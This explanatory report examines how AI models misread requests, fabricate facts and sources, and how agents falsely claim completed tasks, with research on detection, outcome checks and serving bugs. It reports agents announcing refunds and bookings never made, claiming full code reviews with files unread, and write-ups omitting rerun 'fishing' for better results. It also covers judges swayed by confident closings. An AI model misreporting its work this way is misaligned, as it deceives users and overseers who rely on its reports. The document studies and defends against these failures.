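The shop could instruct its assistant to ask every customer whether the kettle is faulty. Of the 100 customers above, 20 would benefit and 80 would have to answer a question they didn't need. Suppose a misreading costs a customer £40 and answering a question is a nuisance worth 50p. Asking everybody would then cost £50 and save £800. If only one customer in 100 had a broken kettle, asking would still cost £50 but save only £40. In general, a question is worth asking if the chance of a misreading, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of asking. This assumes that the customer's answer prevents the misreading.

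*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces what researchers call the value of information to earlier work on interactive systems, including Horvitz's principle that software should consider the burden of a dialogue on the user before starting one to resolve doubts about their goals. The paper applies the idea to training assistants that stay within the effort users choose to put in.

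*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a system that simulates the likely results of asking and of acting, then picks the better option. On the ADAPT benchmark, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6% better than a system that always asked, so more questions don't necessarily mean fewer misreadings. Because the method accounts for users correcting the assistant afterwards, it favours guessing when a mistake is easy to undo, such as a badly chosen list of kettles, and asking when a mistake is hard to undo, such as cancelling an order.

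Liu and colleagues defend guessing more broadly. They argue that users usually expect a provisional answer straight away, and that training for helpfulness makes guessing a rational strategy for a model. They didn't test this on real users. A provisional answer is also useful only if the user can tell that it is provisional, and the customer with the broken kettle couldn't tell.

Asking a question about the wrong detail can make a misreading harder to find. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarifying questions affect users, found that people can feel better understood and become readier to accept an answer even when it still contains unresolved problems. If the assistant asks for the kettle's model number and then explains the 30-day rule anyway, the customer may trust the reply more and see less reason to object.

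Because the request has only two likely readings, the assistant can answer both by saying that the period for a change of mind ended on 9 May, but the shop will repair a faulty kettle free of charge. The other 80 customers have to read one extra sentence, but both the customer and a later reviewer can see which readings the assistant considered. Answering every reading works less well for an open-ended request with dozens of them. Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which could confuse the model about what the user had asked for.

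## Invented facts and sources

Suppose the assistant had understood that the kettle was broken and offered the free repair, and the customer then asked how long it would take. No help page gives a repair time, but the assistant replies that repairs take five to seven working days and cites section 4 of the shop's Repair Charter, a document that does not exist.

A model *fabricates* when it invents a fact, quotation or source and states it as real. Researchers usually call this *hallucination*, though many also use that word for other errors.

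### Why models guess

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, each drawn from the tokens that its training makes likely. Many shops promise repairs in five to seven working days, so those words are a likely continuation of "repairs take", whether or not they are true of the shop in question. A document title with a section number can also be a likely continuation, whether or not the document exists.

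The best-known explanation of why this leads to falsehoods comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The first half of their argument concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Any pretrained model can double as a classifier of statements, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The researchers prove that

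error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − V/E − δ,

where the classifier faces an equal mix of valid and false statements. V/E is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. Both are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, for example, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if the classifier gets 10% of statements about birthdays wrong, the model's own statements about them will be wrong at least about 20% of the time.

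A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how many such facts a model has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the share missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

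A model could still answer "I don't know", but the researchers also argue that developers train and compare models on tests that give no credit for this. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 test questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30. If it answers "I don't know" to those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it scores about 76 but gives about 24 false answers. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score therefore chooses the one that fabricates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer that contains a fabrication.

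Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guessing model would score 76 − 24 = 52 and the honest one would score 70.

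*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this explanation alongside two others, including a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible question correctly. That would leave developers to manage fabrication and warn about it. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program never fabricates if it gives stored answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because a program that says "I don't know" has failed to answer correctly without misleading anyone.

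The other explanation is that human raters encourage guessing during later training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, models learn to satisfy that preference, and LLM judges make the problem worse. If so, models would still have an incentive to guess even if benchmarks adopted new scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment showing that their rule reduces fabrication, so its effect is uncertain.

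Some evidence suggests that models guess most when a guess might be right. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, and the same questions about ones that didn't exist. The models tended to admit ignorance about the nonexistent items but to give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that the training text contains just enough about an obscure item to make a guess worthwhile.

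Searching for documents helps, but the incentive returns whenever the search finds nothing useful, as with the repair time.

### What it takes to catch a fabrication

Some fabrications contradict a document in the transcript, so a careful reader can catch them without looking anything up.

A reply may also cite a real source for something the source doesn't say. Suppose the assistant gives the repair time and cites the manufacturer's manual, which exists but doesn't mention repairs. If the manual isn't in the transcript, the reader has to find it and read enough to be sure. Fan and colleagues describe a model that cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The title and authors were correct, so a reader who checked only those would have approved the claim.

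An invented source, such as the Repair Charter, is often quicker to expose. An employee can search the shop's documents for the title in a minute. Checking takes longer without a complete catalogue, because a failed search may mean only that the source is obscure.

Fabrications are hardest to detect when they cite no source. If an assistant says that limescale is the usual reason a particular model of kettle stops heating, the transcript contains nothing that contradicts the claim and no citation to follow. To check it, the reader needs the manufacturer's fault records or an engineer.

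Web search reduces citation errors but doesn't eliminate them. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that 28.1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims had a faulty reference without search and 6.4% with it. The share of claims whose content the cited source didn't support fell by a much smaller proportion, from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Some errors remained because many papers are PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Reviewers of an assistant with search should therefore expect most citations to exist, but they still need to read the sources to check that they support the claims.

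### Measured rates

OpenAI has published the figures closest to ordinary use, but the clearest ones are old, dating from August 2025. They come from its chart for GPT-5, which covers real ChatGPT traffic with browsing on. GPT-5 Thinking made a major factual error in 4.8% of responses, compared with 22.0% for the earlier model o3.

The 2026 documents are less specific. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI used conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. It counted responses with any factual error and responses that repeated the flagged error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's description of the test doesn't mention whether search was on, and it warns that error rates on such difficult cases are much higher than in production.

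OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test on more typical conversations. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic judge to label the results. The card calls the rate of "fabricated facts" very low but adds that the judge is imprecise for this category. The judge also worked from the model's written reasoning, so it probably caught facts the model knowingly made up and missed unintentional errors. Again, the description does not make clear whether the model could search.

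A more precise figure for Astra, 4.2%, needs caution. It comes from an internal hallucination benchmark in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and were back at the original values a day later. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card barely describes the test and omits even the number of questions. The test may not concern facts about the world. The announcement lists it under alignment, and elsewhere reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2.

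Relative figures can also mislead. *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim* discusses OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer invented claims than the previous Instant model on medical, legal and financial prompts. That could be a drop from 20% to under 10%, or from 2% to under 1%.

Fan and colleagues measured fabrication in longer conversations. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and every message included an instruction to cite sources for facts. They counted a claim as an error if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, they judged each response as a whole and failed it if it used an invented package or function.

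How much depends on the test is clearest from two models that went through several of them:

| Test | Search | What counted as an error | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, real ChatGPT traffic | On | Incorrect claim | 4.5% of claims | – |
| OpenAI, real ChatGPT traffic | On | Major incorrect claim | 4.8% of responses | – |
| OpenAI, prompts resembling ChatGPT use | Probably on | Incorrect claim | 1.1% of claims | 0.8% of claims |
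| OpenAI, prompts resembling ChatGPT use | Probably on | Major error | 7.3% of responses | 5.8% of responses |
| Fan and colleagues | Off | Missing or unsupportive source | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| Fan and colleagues | On | Missing or unsupportive source | – | 38.2% |

The third and fourth rows come from a news report by AIgazine on the GPT-5.2 system card. Another second-hand account, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), reports a rate of 10.9% for the model and a lower rate with browsing, which suggests that the 5.8% comes from a test with browsing on.

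Between OpenAI's two tests, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell by three quarters while its share of responses with a major error rose by half. A change in the model is unlikely to have caused both, so the prompts or the grading probably differed. The rates in the last two rows are much higher partly because the questions were deliberately obscure and because a true claim counted as an error if the cited source didn't support it.

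The lowest fabrication rate in that benchmark was 30.2%, from Claude Opus 4.5 with search, compared with 60.0% without it. But GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on legal questions was slightly higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%). In the three subjects that required citations, rates rose as conversations went on, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply reappeared in later replies. Stronger models have since replaced all of these models, so the benchmark is better evidence of where fabrication occurs than of how often it occurs in late 2026.

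### Invented citations in court

Most fabrications leave no public record, but courts publish their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-generated falsehoods, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor blog Vaquill (2026). Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more often.

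The database dates each decision but not the filing that led to it, so it can't show how long an invented case survived. It does show that some falsehoods reached an official ruling before anyone stopped them. On 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia dealt with two invented cases and two misrepresented ones, which the database attributes to a prosecutor and a judge. The court vacated the trial court's order and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it. Two weeks earlier, a Québec court had annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four nonexistent cases and a nonexistent scholarly work.

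Specialist software doesn't solve the problem. Several of the database's entries from April 2026 list a legal research product, such as CoCounsel or one from LexisNexis, as the source of invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in retrieval-based legal research systems. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* notes that invented cases keep appearing despite training courses for lawyers and court orders on AI use.

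Most of the entries from late April and early May 2026 involve a case that doesn't exist. But Fan and colleagues found that real sources that don't support the claim were far more common than missing ones. The results probably differ because courts mostly catch the form that is easiest to prove. Fabrications are also easier to catch in court, where the other side has a reason to look up every citation and a catalogue to search, than for a customer who reads about the Repair Charter and has neither.

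### Checking an answer claim by claim

Software can do some of this looking up. The usual method is to split an answer into separate claims, search for evidence on each one, and label each claim supported or unsupported. The checker that Fan and colleagues built for their benchmark works in four steps.

A language model first extracts the claims. From the repair reply, it might extract "repairs take five to seven working days" and record the Repair Charter as the source. The checker then searches the web for that source and for evidence. Each search returns five results, and the checker usually opens up to two web pages and one PDF from them. A model decides whether the evidence is enough. If it isn't, the model rewrites the query and the checker searches again, for at most five rounds.

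Next, the checker cuts the documents into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words. Finally, a model decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a fabrication. Cases the model can't decide go to a second model that can search more freely. A shop would search its own documents instead of the web, and the Repair Charter would fail both checks.

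An older checker, SAFE, uses only the short extracts that a search engine displays, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a footnote, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. To compare the methods, two postgraduates spent around ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten responses. Their consensus on whether the source supported each claim matched the new checker's verdict 87.9% of the time and SAFE's 81.8% of the time. The two postgraduates had agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

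Web searches for the ten responses cost about 11 cents. At that price, the searches needed to check one reply in each of the shop's 100,000 weekly conversations would cost $1,100 a week. Running the model that does the reading would cost more than that.

This level of accuracy is adequate for a benchmark where a third of the claims are fabricated, but much less so for a deployment where almost all are true. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the true ones. It would flag 585 claims, of which only about 15% would be false.

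Splitting an answer into separate claims also causes errors. A programming answer may define a function and then use it, and a checker that looks up only the function's name will report that it doesn't exist. For programming, Fan and colleagues therefore had their judge read whole responses. For other subjects, their checker extracted only claims that came with a reference, so it would skip the remark about limescale. No checker of this kind detects omissions, because every sentence of an incomplete answer may be true.

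An unsupported claim can also be true. The shop's workshop may well take six days over a kettle, even though no document says so. The shop might still want to stop the assistant from promising this, but a team that counts every unsupported claim as false will overstate how often customers receive false information.

The opposite mistake, passing a false claim, is harder to notice because a checker can only be as accurate as its sources. It would pass the original kettle reply, for example, because that reply agreed with the old returns page. On the open web, it may find a page that another model wrote. When a judge's order names an invented case, the name enters legal databases, and a careless checker could take the order as evidence that the case exists. UNC Law Library discusses how these databases now display such cases. Requiring a second source helps only if it is independent, and several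 web pages may have copied the same mistake.

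## Agents that report work they did not do

Suppose the workshop can't mend the broken kettle, and the customer asks for the £35 refund the shop gives in such cases. The assistant replies, "Your refund of £35 has been processed," but the payment database contains no refund. This is *false success*, an agent's claim to have completed a task when the outcome shows it did not.

Comparing the agent's closing message with the database tests whether the agent issued the refund it reported. Searching the shop's documents can't test this, because no help page lists who has received a refund.

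| Closing message | Refund in the database? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your refund has been processed" | Yes | Success |
| "Your refund has been processed" | No | False success |
| "I can't issue this refund" | No | Honest failure |
| "I can't issue this refund" | Yes | Unreported action (the customer may claim twice) |

The agent may never have called the refund tool for the broken toaster, may have called it for the wrong order, or may have overlooked an error. A reader can find each of these mistakes in the transcript, though not the missing refund itself.

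*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, traces a false claim by an agent that was booking a flight. The agent clicked "Pay", and the browser tool's output included a suggestion to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent only waited, then reported a dialog saying that the payment was complete. No such dialog appears in the tool's output, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, again without checking the result, and reported seeing the reservation details. It then put two "confirmed" flights in the user's calendar, which would have looked like proof to a user who checked there, and announced that the booking was complete.

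### How often agents do this

The most detailed study is Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, from June 2026. Most of its data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company and the agent handles the request with tools. Software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Advani took 9,876 of these conversations from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the agent failed in 1,730 of the conversations.

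Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion. "I cannot", "unable to process" and transfers to a human counted as admissions of failure. Advani classed the failure as a false success if the message contained only claims (616 cases), as honest if it contained only admissions (753), and as ambiguous if it contained both or neither (361).

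| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently of the agent and can say, for example, that the phone still has no signal before the conversation ends. Advani suggests that this check reduces false success, but presents this as a hypothesis because only one domain works this way and it produced just 15 cases. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

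Human annotators labelled 200 of the failures before seeing the phrase-based label, and their labels matched it in 91.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86. The sample excluded ambiguous cases.

The phrases are a good guide to how the agent closed the conversation, but weaker evidence that it didn't do what it announced, because the search didn't compare the message with the tool calls. For example, an airline agent might cancel a booking against the rules and truthfully write that the booking "has been cancelled". The conversation would count as a false success because the database would be wrong and the message would contain a claim. The annotators read whole conversations and may have caught some of these cases, but their task was to classify how the agent closed.

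Advani's other dataset comes from AppWorld, where coding agents run errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so identifying what they claimed doesn't depend on their wording. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, the agent wrote "success". The figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. The agents also used old models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo.

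Newer agents also report work they did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, review tasks such as auditing the code of a billing service. Software counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Checking the transcript is enough to detect these false claims, because they are about what the agent itself read.

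### Why LLM judges did poorly

Advani also tested whether software could find the false successes in tau2-bench, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) as the measure. If a detector gives every conversation a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The proportion of false successes among the conversations doesn't affect AUROC.

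Five LLM judges each read about 300 conversations under five prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message in place, it got 0.58. It got 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task description, including the actions a correct agent would take.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident ending as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated conversations that ended with a claim to have done the work 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than those that ended with an admission that it was not done, whatever had happened.

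A much simpler detector did better. It counts the words and word pairs in a conversation, gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere (a method called TF-IDF), and learns from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks not in its training data. It takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found only 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge. False successes made up about 7% of the detector's test conversations, but the paper's precision and recall figures imply that they made up about 45% of the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge could find at most 22% of them by flagging 10% of the conversations. This ceiling doesn't affect the gap in AUROC.

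The AppWorld comparison has a different flaw. Advani asked judges whether the agent had completed its task, then scored them on how well their answers separated false successes from honest failures. But the agent had failed in both cases, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.5. The best judge's score of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that the judges are weak. The simple detector's 0.95 shows that it can tell two kinds of failure apart, which is less useful than finding failures among successes.

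The 0.83 on tau2-bench should also be read with some caution, because the labels depend partly on phrases in the closing message, which the detector learns from. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most informative words and phrases, which lowered AUROC by only 0.001. Training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.92. However, both checks appear to have used the same tasks for training and testing, so the detector may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

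The detector also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. When it was trained on airline conversations and applied to retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.69 at best. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company using the detector in a new domain would first have to find those examples another way.

The judges in this study were well behind the best models by late 2026, and later work is more favourable to LLM judges. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that coding agents wrote in real sessions with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. They then gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the record of the work before it. With a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the model scored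 about 80% on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over faithful and unfaithful reports. When it instead checked each claim against the record, guided by a list of common errors, it scored 93.06%.

Macro-F1 and AUROC aren't comparable, and Yang and colleagues' task was easier in one respect, because the correct labels came from the same records that the model read. But Baek and colleagues also found that their judge generally caught false claims when it had to answer narrow yes-or-no questions. For example, when one agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, the judge checked the call to the email tool and found no attachment. Advani's results may therefore apply mainly to judges that give one overall verdict on a persuasive conversation, and less to judges that compare each claim with the record. One of Advani's prompts did include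 a checklist, but its questions were general, such as whether the tool results indicated success.

### An error page that became a news analysis

Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents of silent failure in a personal assistant in daily use. The assistant runs on one Mac, with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight model providers, and sends its results over WhatsApp and Discord. Unlike a benchmark, it had no correct answers to compare its results with, so somebody had to notice each failure, which took between 13 hours and 60 days.

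One incident began with a malformed character in text that the system had copied from the web. A nightly job was sending batches of notes to a model to extract noteworthy points, which another model call would combine into a digest. The character made the job fail halfway through writing a request, so the model service received an incomplete one and returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

The job's logging function printed this message to the same output channel as the results, so the program that collected the results stored the error text as if it were notes. When the job prompted a model to find connections in the stored material, the model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The assistant delivered the analysis as part of a routine digest.

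The most important of Wu's several safeguards was an instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel. Anyone who had read the input to the last model call would have seen the error messages at once, but a user who received only the digest would have had to doubt the news itself to notice the problem.

A person looking at the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The clues included a shallow digest and an analysis that never arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests, which check small parts of a program automatically, and 827 further checks kept passing during most of the incidents. The tests' poor record partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents, because a fault that a test caught never became a silent failure. The 70% figure also doesn't show that reading transcripts works, since the person was reading what a user receives, and a job that never runs leaves no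 transcript.

Ordinary software also reported success when it had failed. In a weekly review job, the call to the model failed, and a fallback routine sent out leftover headings as if they were the review. The job's status file still recorded that the model had done its work. The failure that went unnoticed longest, for 60 days, affected backups to an external disk. The operating system was blocking both the backup job and the tools for diagnosing the problem. Those tools returned empty results, which were recorded as normal.

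These figures describe one system, whose operator may be unusually attentive. Wu and Claude, which helped to build and run the system, classified the incidents without independent annotators. The study can't include failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest may have lasted well over 60 days.

### Correct outcomes, broken procedures

An agent can leave the database correct and still treat the customer improperly. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term *corrupt success* for a task that an agent completes while breaking a rule or misinforming somebody. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They then gave GPT-5 each conversation, the company's policy and the correct solution, and had it check for six kinds of violation, including forbidden actions,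 false statements about policy and disregard for the user's stated wishes.

Between 27% and 78% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as successes contained at least one violation. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Mistral-Large-3 the highest, though GPT-5 may have judged its own work leniently. The researchers reviewed all 131 successes that the judge had flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. This review measured the judge's precision on those tasks, but not how many violations it missed.

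In one case, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but then passed the customer to a human colleague with a note that began "Gold member". The agent received full marks on the benchmark because it had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. In another case, an agent changed a booking correctly but told the customer that one of the flights left at 5 pm, although the tool had returned 23:00. The customer would have waited six hours at the airport. Reading the transcripts could reveal both errors, which a database check would miss.

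The benchmark was sometimes wrong. In one task, a simulated customer had a ticket that the rules didn't allow the agent to cancel, and agreed to buy a new one. The customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the purchase, so the agent couldn't book the flight. The benchmark counted this as a success because the database hadn't changed. If the agent had booked the flight, as the policy allowed, it would have scored zero. If tau2-bench has kept any such tasks, some of Advani's false successes may be cases where agents truthfully reported a legitimate booking.

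A report can also mislead by leaving out how the agent obtained a result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training method. Both struggled, so they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a method look better. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. Both write-ups also described the methods as more novel than they were. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups' account of the methods wasn't directly untrue, but that researchers had to check every result because of the omissions. The reported scores were real, so researchers had to look at how many runs each agent had made and discount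 the gains that came from repetition.

### Checking the outcome

The direct remedy for false success is to check the outcome before accepting the agent's claim. In the shop, software could hold back the message about the £35 refund, search the payment records for a refund of that amount on that order, and send the message only if it found one. To catch the toaster case, it would have to search again the next morning, after the overnight job.

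*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) measured the benefit of such a check. When the system accepted the agent's own report, 21 of 56 trials ended in a false completion, even with everything working normally. Checking the actual state at the moment of the report reduced that number to one. When the system had faults, accepting the agent's report led to 37 false completions in 56 trials.

The check on an agent's work should be independent of the agent. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of coding agents, examined 45 failures, 35 of which ended in a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement. The agents had no access to the acceptance criteria, so they made up their own and checked their work against those. In three cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy and blamed something other than its work, such as a defect in its own test.

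*StateAct* (2026) describes a checker for agents that operate computers. The checker receives only the user's original request and access to the machine, not the agent's messages or plan, so a persuasive account from the agent can't influence it. It must find the file or record that the request names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If the work is incomplete, it sends the agent back, at most three times. *StructAgent* (2026) uses a similar check on a spreadsheet task that required 21 cities. The agent filled in eight and announced that it had finished, but the checker kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

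Checking evidence the agent already has can catch false claims of completion. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. A separate judge that saw only the final camera images identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

It makes sense to concentrate checks of agents' reports on claims of success. In part of *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the evidence didn't support nine of the reports, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

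An outcome check is weaker in a live service than in a benchmark, because a benchmark specifies the correct final state. The shop's software can confirm that a £35 refund exists, but not that £35 was the right amount. If the customer had paid £53, the message and the database would show the same wrong amount. The check also fails if the record it reads is wrong, such as when a payment system marks a refund as sent before the bank has accepted it.

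For some claims, the shop has no record to check. The assistant may say that it has asked a courier to redirect a parcel, but the courier's system may not let the shop see whether the request went through. It may promise that a colleague will phone tomorrow, which nobody can confirm today. A reply that only gives information, such as the digest with the invented platform crisis, leaves no outcome to check. The digest did arrive, so a delivery check would have passed. Only comparing it with an independent news source or the model's input could have shown that its contents were false.

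## Quality losses caused by serving and product changes

A change to the software around a model can make faults like an outdated date, an invented charter or a missing refund more common across all conversations. Suppose the shop's assistant gives a wrong reply in 2% of its 100,000 weekly conversations, and a change at the company that runs the model raises this to 3%. Another 1,000 customers a week now get a wrong reply. A reviewer who reads one of their transcripts will find the kind of mistake the assistant has always made and can't tell whether the change caused it, so the loss is visible only when somebody compares the two rates.

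### How answers get worse without an error

A company that serves a large model spreads requests over many servers, which may have different chips and settings. If its routing software picks an unsuitable server, the customer still gets a reply with HTTP status 200, the code for success.

Lowering *numerical precision*, the number of digits a chip uses to store each number, makes a model faster and cheaper to run. The extra rounding slightly changes the probability of each token, so if two tokens are almost equally likely, the model may choose a different one. These probabilities also fluctuate when nobody has changed anything. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, attribute this partly to batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together and each can affect the arithmetic for the others.

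Servers keep finished work in a *prompt cache* so that they don't have to process a long conversation from the beginning at every message. Caching shouldn't alter the reply, but faulty code for managing the cache can discard text that the model still needs. *Context trimming* deliberately removes text when a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read. The software drops the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary, and the customer's request for a French plug may be lost. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses summaries. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's account of its investigation into complaints, reports that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew.

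An edit to the system prompt affects every conversation at once. If a shop adds a line asking for shorter replies, its assistant may stop mentioning free repairs.

Software that relays requests between applications and models can introduce its own faults. Pandey and Singh, whose stress test mixed up conversation histories, also describe a bug in LiteLLM, a widely used relay. A model that makes several tool calls at once sends them in numbered pieces. LiteLLM numbered every piece 0, so the application joined the instructions for separate calls into one malformed command and saved it in the conversation history. An error appeared only with the next message, and it led engineers to suspect the network.

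Pandey and Singh's catalogue has no entry for a decline in a model's own behaviour. They accepted only reports with a known mechanism, which ruled out complaints that "the model got worse". They also drew their reports from the issue trackers of three relay products, where such a decline is unlikely to be explained. Anthropic has published two accounts that trace vague complaints of this kind to specific faults.

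### Three serving bugs in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs.

| Bug | Introduced | Requests affected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released on 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
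| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Dropped tokens | 25–26 August | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, probably also to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

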